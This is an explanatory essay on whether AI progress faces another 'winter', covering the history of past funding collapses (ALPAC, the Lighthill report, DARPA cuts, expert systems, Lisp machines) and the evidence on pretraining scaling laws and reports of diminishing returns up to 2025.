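# AI winter or continued progress: what reasoning models and long agent tasks show about whether AI gains will last

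## What a winter, a stall and a bubble are

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence research, interest in the field and the field's reputation all fall sharply. Histories of AI usually describe two, one starting in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh accepts only the later one, which he describes as a two-decade slump. Since 2022, critics of the present boom have repeatedly predicted another winter.

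Stalls and bubbles are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A stall is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in what the best AI systems can do, whatever happens to investment. In a bubble, investors pay for returns that do not arrive, and prices and spending then fall. Investors can keep funding a field after it stalls, and a bubble can burst while the field is advancing quickly, so evidence of a bubble is weak evidence of a stall.

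### The panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. There was then a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that imitated the judgement of human specialists by applying hundreds of hand-written rules. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published record of the panel, opens with a worst case from the panel's chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University. He imagined that the Strategic Computing Initiative, an AI programme that had promised self-driving vehicles and was run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would collapse within five years. Japan would also give up its rival "fifth generation" computer project, every start-up would fail and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody could then get money for anything connected with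 AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase played on "nuclear winter", the global cooling scientists feared if a nuclear war filled the atmosphere with soot. McDermott thought an AI winter was unlikely, even in a milder form.

Later accounts differ from the panel's record. *AI Winter*, an encyclopedia entry by Umbrello (2021), credits the phrase to the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. It also repeats the researcher Daniel Crevier's description of winters as a row of falling dominoes, in which researchers turn cynical, then the mass media, then the funding bodies, and serious research freezes. Many retellings present this chain as the panel's own prediction, but it does not appear in the record, and Schank, who was on the panel, called the press "completely and utterly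 irrelevant". Minsky was not on the panel.

Schank's chain of events began with corporate customers. Large companies such as Xerox and Exxon were setting up AI groups, and many of the people in them had little training in AI. When those groups produced less than the companies hoped, Schank expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the DARPA staff who handled the research. The government would then cut funding because business had lost patience, even if the technology needed only a few more years.

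John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the best-known expert system of the day, doubted that the field would lose its funding because of disappointment. He considered four beliefs that might prove false, about what tasks the systems could do, how little training it took to build one, how many projects would succeed, and how rarely a finished system would make mistakes. He argued that customers disappointed on any of these points would end up better informed and carry on. An audience member objected that the companies with the least expertise were spending heavily and expected a great deal. Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the collapse was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it.

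### Capability, money and use

When people talk about a coming AI winter, they mostly mix up what AI systems can do, how much money is spent building them, and how much people use them. Each affects the others, but they can move in different directions for years.

In early 2025, AI technology advanced while investors briefly lost confidence in it. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of the leading models at a much lower training cost. Investors responded by taking hundreds of billions of dollars off the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as Goswami (2026) recounts in *The AI Investment Cycle*. Their confidence returned once they decided that cheaper training would lead developers to train more often.

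A technology can improve faster than organisations learn to use it. American factories took roughly 30 years after the first electric motors arrived to show a gain in the productivity statistics, because their owners had to redesign the whole factory floor around the new machines. Goswami expects AI to follow a similar path, perhaps faster, and argues that the speed at which organisations adopt it will decide whether today's investment pays off. If that is right, a better model is not enough to make an investment pay off, and a disappointing year of revenue is poor evidence about the model's quality.

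Even "money" covers several things. Share prices can drop in an afternoon, while companies plan their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) years ahead. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 survey expected one or more of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure to announce cutbacks by the following spring. Share prices had already fallen by the time of the survey, but the cut in spending was still a forecast. In the table below, "money" means the funds that go into developing and running AI, since those are what is lost in a winter.

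| | Capability rising | Capability flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Money rising** | Boom | Stalled boom |
| **Money falling** | Deflated bubble | Full winter |

Together, the speakers in Austin had already described all four. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a boom in which some expert-system companies would fail, but there would be enough successes to hold people's interest, and government funding would probably grow. Drew McDermott's worst case was a full winter, in which the projects fail and the funding disappears.

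Schank also feared a stalled boom. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund, and Schank saw talent leaving for companies that built products from old ideas. The "dark ages" he warned of would come from a shortage of science, despite ample funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile, and he expected the next four or five years to be among the most exciting in research.

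Britain's railway mania of the 1840s shows how a bubble can deflate and still leave infrastructure behind. At its peak, in 1845–46, planned investment in railways reached about 7 per cent of national income. Dividends then averaged around 2 per cent, against the 10 per cent that promoters had promised, and most of the original investors lost money. Yet by 1850 Britain had 6,000 miles of railway. Goswami uses the case to argue that AI infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that pay for it. The comparison suits buildings and power lines better than chips, which age much faster than track. EconoFact, a publication on economic policy, describes a related ending called a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but companies cannot turn enough of them into profit to repay investors.

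As with the railways, a technology can last even if the first people to finance it overpay. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) starts by asking whether AI assets are in a bubble or the market is pricing a durable technology that will find uses across the economy. This common way of putting the question looks misleading, because both can be true.

Bubbles are also hard to date, because the usual definition is prices far above what the assets are intrinsically worth (Rogelberg, 2026), and nobody can observe intrinsic worth directly. Rogelberg reports the view of John Higgins, an economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, that the bubble in AI shares had already burst by March 2026. Other commentators said in November that it had burst.

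If a bubble deflated and the slump lasted many years and damaged the field's reputation, that would count as an AI winter whether or not the technology had stopped improving. Finding out whether it has stopped takes evidence about the systems themselves, and to understand that evidence a reader needs some idea of how developers build and test them.

### How developers build and test current systems

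The leading AI systems are large language models, programs that read and produce text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with its broadest stage, pretraining. The model reads passages from a very large collection of books, web pages and computer code, and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that did come next. The error on that fragment is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is zero if the model was certain and right, and about 0.69 if it gave the right fragment a 50 per cent chance. Grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help with prediction, so a model learns a good deal of each as its average error falls. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate this error to model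 size, the quantity of data and the amount of computation.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text plausibly but is unreliable at following instructions or solving problems. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Sometimes the scores reflect what human judges prefer. For verifiable tasks, a computer can do the grading by running a program against a set of tests or checking a math answer against the known one. Automatic grading is practical to repeat millions of times, which helps explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. It is harder to say how far the gains spread to work that no computer can grade.

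Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given an algebra problem, such a model may write pages of working in which it sets up an equation, substitutes the result back in, finds a contradiction and starts again with another method. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The extra text costs money because the model has to compute all of it, but developers can often get more accurate answers to hard problems by allowing more working.

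An agent is a model that works in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. To repair a faulty program, an agent might read the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again, perhaps hundreds of times. Researchers measure agents' progress by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need to do the task.

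"Measured capability" mostly means scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, so anyone can compare one model with another or this year's models with last year's. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. It then no longer separates them, and flat scores on it are not evidence of a stall. Rising scores can also overstate how useful a system is in an office, because benchmark tasks usually have clearer instructions and more easily checked answers than real work.

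All of this takes computation, or "compute", and the stage at which developers use it matters to any forecast about money. Training compute is used to make a model, in jobs that run for weeks or months in large central facilities. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time somebody asks it a question or sets an agent to work. A laboratory short of cash can postpone its next training run, but demand for inference depends on customers and can keep growing after the laboratory has cut back. Goswami cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computation in 2026. Reasoning models and agents increase that share because they use much more compute per request.

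### The situation in December 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 10 per cent in one November week, but scores on capability tests have kept rising. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interprets the fall as investors' judgement on how companies finance AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks the bubble is ending. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) cites AI companies' continuing struggle to make a profit and Nvidia's retreat from financing its own customers. Three days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he had accepted that the models may be getting better, though perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions invested. David Cahn, an early-stage investor with money at stake in the answer, agrees that spending on data centres had become unsustainable.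 But in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) argues that the technology is making "incredible progress" and that the market has yet to notice.

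## The two AI winters and their causes

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980, although the first large funding cut came in 1966 and affected only machine translation. The second winter began around 1987. In each episode, researchers made promises and received funding, the work met a technical obstacle, and people with influence over the funding judged the work. The severity of the obstacle and the size of the subsequent cuts varied greatly.

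### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It used a dictionary of 250 Russian words, which linguists had marked with numbered tags, and six rules for using the tags. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of", and the program chose between them by checking the tag on the previous word. After *nauka* ("science"), it chose "of". In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years". He estimated that scientific and technical writing could need as many as a hundred rules.

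The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for the research that followed, most of it on translating Russian scientific papers. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) used the committee's appendix to estimate that American translation research had received $12–13 million, since the Air Force had probably spent much of its share on computer equipment.

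The technical obstacle was ambiguity. Six rules could cover sixty chosen sentences, but words in ordinary text kept appearing in new senses and contexts. ALPAC printed passages from four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. Two of the systems printed both meanings of *luk*, "onion/bow". Another translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally as "the maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

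ALPAC also reported a test in which people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editors could correct the text, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while its outside contractors charged $33. Another government service, which used freelance specialists, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. It had 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 of them in an average month, so machines were not needed to fill a shortage of translators.

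The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It still wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year. Before publication, reviewers at the National Academy worried that sponsors might read the report as a reason to stop funding this research too.

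According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, named only a few American institutions with active projects. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and research carried on in Europe and Japan. Hutchins agrees with the committee about the quality of the translations but faults it for considering only the needs of American officials and scientists who read Russian. He also thinks the committee was unfair to compare the output of general systems, two of them still prototypes, with the 1954 demonstration, which its designers had built around its own test sentences.

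### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's cut came seven years later and affected AI more widely. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and called the result a highly personal view. The council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). A later introduction to the volume describes the commission as a request for an unbiased view, but Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money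 from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

Lighthill had plenty of promises to examine. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". In 1972 scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

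Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising printed characters, and category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made respectable but disappointing progress. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect them through general work on problem solving, language and the coordination of hand and eye. He judged that it was failing to do so, and that the case for treating AI as a single field was therefore failing too.

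Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to find a ten-step plan and has ten choices at each step. There are ten billion possible plans, and a computer that checks a million per second needs almost three hours to check them all. A fifteen-step plan has a quadrillion possibilities, and the same computer needs about 32 years. A machine ten times faster can handle only one more step in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

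Programs could reduce the number of plans they had to consider by using heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most of the choices. If a heuristic cuts the options at each step from ten to two, a ten-step problem has 1,024 possible plans instead of 10 billion. Lighthill acknowledged that this worked and praised DENDRAL, a Stanford University program that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. But people had supplied the chemical knowledge, so he saw DENDRAL as evidence for narrow programs and against general ones. He took the same view of computer chess, in which the best programs had reached the level of a good English county club player by using human estimates of which positions were strong.

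He also wanted practical AI work to compete with ordinary engineering. A British company had used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied the regulator that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI research had nothing comparable to offer industry.

The most impressive counterexample at the time was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that discussed and moved blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English. Lighthill admired it but expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended to a larger world. Winograd later reached a similar opinion. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts that he said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even with blocks.

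Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that category B had its own scientific aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Both replies have merit. The combinatorial explosion rules out checking every possibility, but hardly anyone was proposing to do that, and a program can still learn from experience which possibilities to ignore, as the strongest chess programs now do. In 1973, though, nobody had a learning method that scaled up, and Lighthill was right about the programs he could inspect.

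The report contained no costed proposals. It affected British AI by causing senior academics and the research council to lose confidence in the field for almost a decade. A few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, continued their research. British AI next received major support through the government's £350 million Alvey programme for computing, which followed a review meeting in September 1982.

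### The cuts at DARPA

In the United States, AI research depended on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. From 1962 it funded large groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and Haigh repeats an estimate that it spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Its managers gave money to groups they knew, without holding a formal competition or requiring them to commit to particular results.

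These easy terms ended around 1970. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes two changes in 1969. Lawrence Roberts became head of DARPA's computing office and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which officials and Congress could question. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, prompted by worry about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. It restricted the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use.

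Roberts's own project ran into trouble under the new conditions. In 1971 he committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, and planned a second five-year stage. He wanted a system that recognised 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Five years later HARPY, one of two systems from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to this goal and may have exceeded it. Its designers kept the search manageable by building knowledge of what the speaker might say into the program, which made it hard to transfer to another subject.

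Nobody had decided at the start how to test the systems. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second stage. According to the National Research Council, the programme ran for its full five years, although many retellings have an angry DARPA cancelling Carnegie Mellon's contract in 1974.

Accounts of DARPA's wider cuts also conflict. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that people at the agency talked of teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. But the National Research Council found that the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", and that researchers felt the change mainly as demands for interim reports and tangible results. The council relied largely on published histories and interviews with leaders of AI laboratories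 rather than an audit of budgets, but those leaders had little reason to play down their losses.

The speech research survived. At Carnegie Mellon, James Baker had built a recogniser called DRAGON around hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states and calculate which sequence of words most probably produced the sounds. He and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982, which in 1997 released a program that took dictation at normal speaking speed with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984. This time its managers agreed the tests with researchers beforehand, and the annual evaluations that followed were an early version of today's benchmarks.

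### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh thinks the first AI winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computer science. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

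He accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs, so their troubles came to be seen as the history of the whole field. Most AI researchers worked elsewhere and had no large DARPA contracts to lose.

His figures measure interest in AI better than they measure funding. Joining SIGART cost far less than running a laboratory, and a field can gain members while its largest grants shrink. Counts of a phrase in books also include the several books that attacked AI. But the National Research Council's finding about DARPA supports him on funding too, at least for the three largest American centres.

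British AI and American machine translation each lost funding and reputation. For American AI as a whole, the evidence does not show the combined fall in funding, interest and reputation that would count as a winter. The "first winter" seems to have been a set of separate cuts between 1966 and 1976 that later writers treated as one event.

### Expert systems and XCON

Companies provided much of the money for the next boom. Its products were expert systems, narrow programs built on human knowledge, which was the one approach Lighthill had found encouraging. Each system stored this knowledge as rules, and a general program called an inference engine worked out which rules applied to a given case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, wrote down what they said as rules, ran test cases, and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who did most to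 promote the idea, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

XCON seemed to prove him right. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many configurations, and staff had to turn each customer's requirements into a workable list of parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, later a speaker on the 1984 panel, designed XCON to do this. A rule might add a cabinet to an order that includes a disk drive if the existing cabinet has no free slot. The first version had 480 rules. It removed a long stage of review and testing and shortened delivery times by months. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though another common account puts the savings at $40 million over six years.

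By 1985, companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. Peter Hart, a researcher who had co-founded an expert-system business, remembered new companies appearing at the rate of "what seemed like one a week".

The weakness of expert systems was upkeep. When a manufacturer introduced a new part or changed a procedure, the old rules could give wrong answers until someone rewrote them. New rules could also conflict with existing ones. McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Even if each of them cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been under $9 million, which DEC could afford if its reported annual savings were even roughly accurate. Few other companies had a problem as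 valuable to solve as configuring VAX orders. Many firms that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

Customers stopped buying expert systems, and investors then stopped funding start-ups, without any committee having passed judgement on the technology. Haigh compares the business with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. They also began as an ambitious research idea, developed mainly at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, and reached the market at about the same time through start-ups with university connections. Companies such as Oracle made them a standard part of corporate computing. Expert systems fared differently, in Haigh's account, because most customers never developed the skills to use them well.

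In 1983 Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, began Cyc, a project to fix brittleness by writing down the everyday knowledge that specialists take for granted. He expected that after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, although it has grown to 30 million rules and a private company still develops it.

The National Research Council cites estimates from the late 1990s that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use and that the North American market was worth roughly $250 million. It regards the episode as a failure to meet expectations as much as a failure of technology, and blames part of the disappointment on the word "expert". Some users had started calling the programs "knowledge-based systems", and during the 1990s other developers sold much the same idea as "business logic".

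### Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. For some years, these workstations ran Lisp faster than ordinary computers did. The main customers were research laboratories and the new corporate AI groups.

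Makers of general-purpose workstations sold to a far larger market and could spend more on improving their processors. By 1987 machines from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp well at a much lower price, and software companies had produced good versions of the language for them. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within about a year. By the early 1990s most of the specialist companies had failed.

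This collapse did not affect Lisp programs, because customers could run them on the cheaper machines. Demand for expert systems was also weakening, and it is hard to say how many sales the hardware makers would have kept without competition from Sun. But a cheaper substitute was enough to ruin those companies, regardless of the state of AI technology.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

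Governments had joined the boom largely out of fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, designed to reason logically and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that only massive public investment in expert systems could stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain started Alvey, Europe started a joint research programme called ESPRIT, and the US government sponsored an industrial consortium that became the home of Cyc.

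The Fifth Generation project ended quietly in 1992 without reaching its original goals. It had built working machines for logical reasoning, but ordinary processors improved faster, as they had with Lisp machines. The project probably affected AI funding more abroad than in Japan, because foreign officials had used Japan to justify their own budgets and lost that argument when Japan failed to pull ahead.

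The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed faster hardware, so it paid for better chips and parallel computers as well as for AI.

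Speech recognition went well, but most of the other AI projects disappointed, and federal budget cuts added to the pressure. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the land vehicle. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, write that the agency's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The agency shifted its emphasis to high-performance computing for numerical problems. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group, which had worked on the vehicle, still laid an important foundation for later self-driving cars.

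The decline that followed in the United States and Britain was long. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

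### Research that advanced during the second winter

Several methods behind today's AI made progress in these years. Neural networks, which adjust numerical weights to fit examples, had been out of favour since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise. Extra layers removed the limitation, but researchers then needed a way to calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers had contributed to a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate each weight's share of it, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Bell Laboratories used the method to train networks to read handwritten digits, with examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 the technology went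 into commercial cheque-reading machines.

Judea Pearl changed how AI programs handled uncertainty. Expert systems had either treated statements as true or false or used arbitrary rules to give them rough confidence scores. In a Bayesian network, which Pearl described fully in a 1988 book, links between variables carry probabilities. A medical network might connect diseases to symptoms, and each new test result would change the probability of every disease connected to it. A 1995 textbook that emphasized such methods quickly became the standard at universities worldwide.

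Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead used a large collection of text to estimate which words were likely to follow others. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. In 1984 the group's speech recogniser could handle 5,000 words, but it took all night to process a sentence on a mainframe. By the end of the 1990s a home computer could transcribe continuous speech. In the late 1980s, about twenty years after ALPAC, the group also applied statistics to machine translation, with equally striking results.

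This research continued partly because its funders did not think of it as AI. IBM wanted a new market for its mainframes, and the Postal Service wanted to sort mail automatically. Many neural network researchers worked in psychology or electrical engineering departments and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. According to Haigh, the loss of faith in rule-based AI also made room for other ideas. Still, the winter made grants harder to get and left fewer openings for graduate students and junior researchers. Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, and nobody can say how much sooner they would have succeeded with more money and faster computers.

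### Comparing the causes

According to Haigh, early AI was so exposed to changes in government policy because the work was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and had no commercial products that might have attracted other sponsors. The table compares dependence on a few funders with three other possible causes: a technical ceiling, a missed deadline for a promised result, and a cheaper substitute.

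| Episode | Few funders | Technical ceiling | Dated promise missed | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Yes, three agencies | Yes, ambiguity | Yes | Yes, human translators |
| British AI, 1973 | Yes, one research council | Yes, combinatorial explosion | Partly, as some dates were still ahead | For some tasks, conventional engineering |
| DARPA speech research, 1976 | Yes, one agency | Partly, narrow subjects only | Disputed | No |
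| Expert systems, late 1980s | No, many companies | Yes, brittleness and upkeep | No clear date | No |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | No | No | No | Yes, general workstations |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Yes, one government | Partly | Yes | Yes, ordinary processors |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | Yes, one agency | Yes, in vision and language | Yes | No |

No single cause appears in every row. A technical limit comes closest, but the limits differed in kind. Translation programs that used hand-written rules could not have produced good general translations in 1966 at any price. Expert systems were limited by the cost of upkeep. XCON did its job and its owner could afford to maintain it, but other companies found that their systems cost more to maintain than they were worth.

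The Lisp machine makers lost their market even though there was no sign that the technology had stopped improving. DARPA also declined to continue its speech programme, which had probably met its target. In both cases, the funding ended for reasons that had little to do with what the systems could do. Machine translation is the clearest opposite case, because its funding ended, its promises failed and its technical progress stalled at the same time.

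The number of funders seems to have affected the speed of a collapse more than its likelihood. ALPAC had to convince three agencies and Lighthill one council, and each did so with a single report. With expert systems, thousands of customers and investors decided separately. The decline took years, and parts of the business were still trading a decade later.

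## Whether larger training runs stopped paying off

Most predictions of an AI winter since 2022 depend on AI progress reaching a technical limit. Critics argue that pretraining has already reached its limit, so bigger models and more text no longer make AI systems much better. Their argument has some basis, because researchers have known since 2020 that each improvement of this kind takes far more computing power than the one before.

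### Steady gains at multiplying cost

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper, found that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in computation, data and model size. Each tenfold increase in computation, for example, lowers the error by the same percentage.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

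L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average prediction error, or loss. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. A and B set how much error comes from limited model size and limited text, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, since nobody can be certain how a writer will continue a sentence. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

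If a developer makes a model ten times larger and changes nothing else, N^a grows by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.19, so the size-related term A/N^a falls to about 46 per cent of its original value. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 21 per cent, but the model is then a hundred times its original size.

Hoffmann's team tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on most tests, although Gopher was four times larger and had used about the same amount of computation. Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size. The lesson was to increase model size (N) and the amount of text (D) together, which takes much more compute because training compute is roughly proportional to N multiplied by D. The table starts from Chinchilla and applies the formula to two tenfold increases in both.

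| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss above E. The first lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. The gains in the formula shrink without stopping suddenly, but a company can still reach a point where the next increase costs more than it can raise or earn back.

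Developers may run out of text before they run out of money. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. The training run in the last row of the table would use nearly half of that, and a run one step larger would need 1,400 trillion. If developers could find no more than 14 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.086, and even an infinitely large model could improve on the second row by only 0.038.

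Developers can partly get around the shortage by choosing better text, training on the same text several times, or having models write more. The formula doesn't account for differences in text quality, and its constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed DeepMind's results in 2024 and got different values for them.

### Claims of a wall, 2022 to 2025

In March 2022, a few weeks before the Chinchilla paper, Gary Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling might already be near its limits, and that progress would require combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. He pointed out that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, invented facts and reasoned badly, and that some larger models had improved little on tests of truthfulness and common sense. He was right that a lower prediction error does not guarantee better reasoning. But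 a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model built by largely the same method.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at programming. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on insiders, who said that particular models had fallen short of expectations. Checking whether the scaling laws had broken down would have required each model's loss and training compute, which the companies kept secret, but many readers concluded that the laws had failed.

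OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the model's developers, OpenAI's convention was that each full version number meant a hundredfold increase in scale. Half a number would then mean about a tenfold increase. If scale here means compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a tenfold increase removes just under 30 per cent of the error above E, so a modest improvement did not show that the law had failed. But GPT-4.5 was poor value for customers. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of its standard model GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

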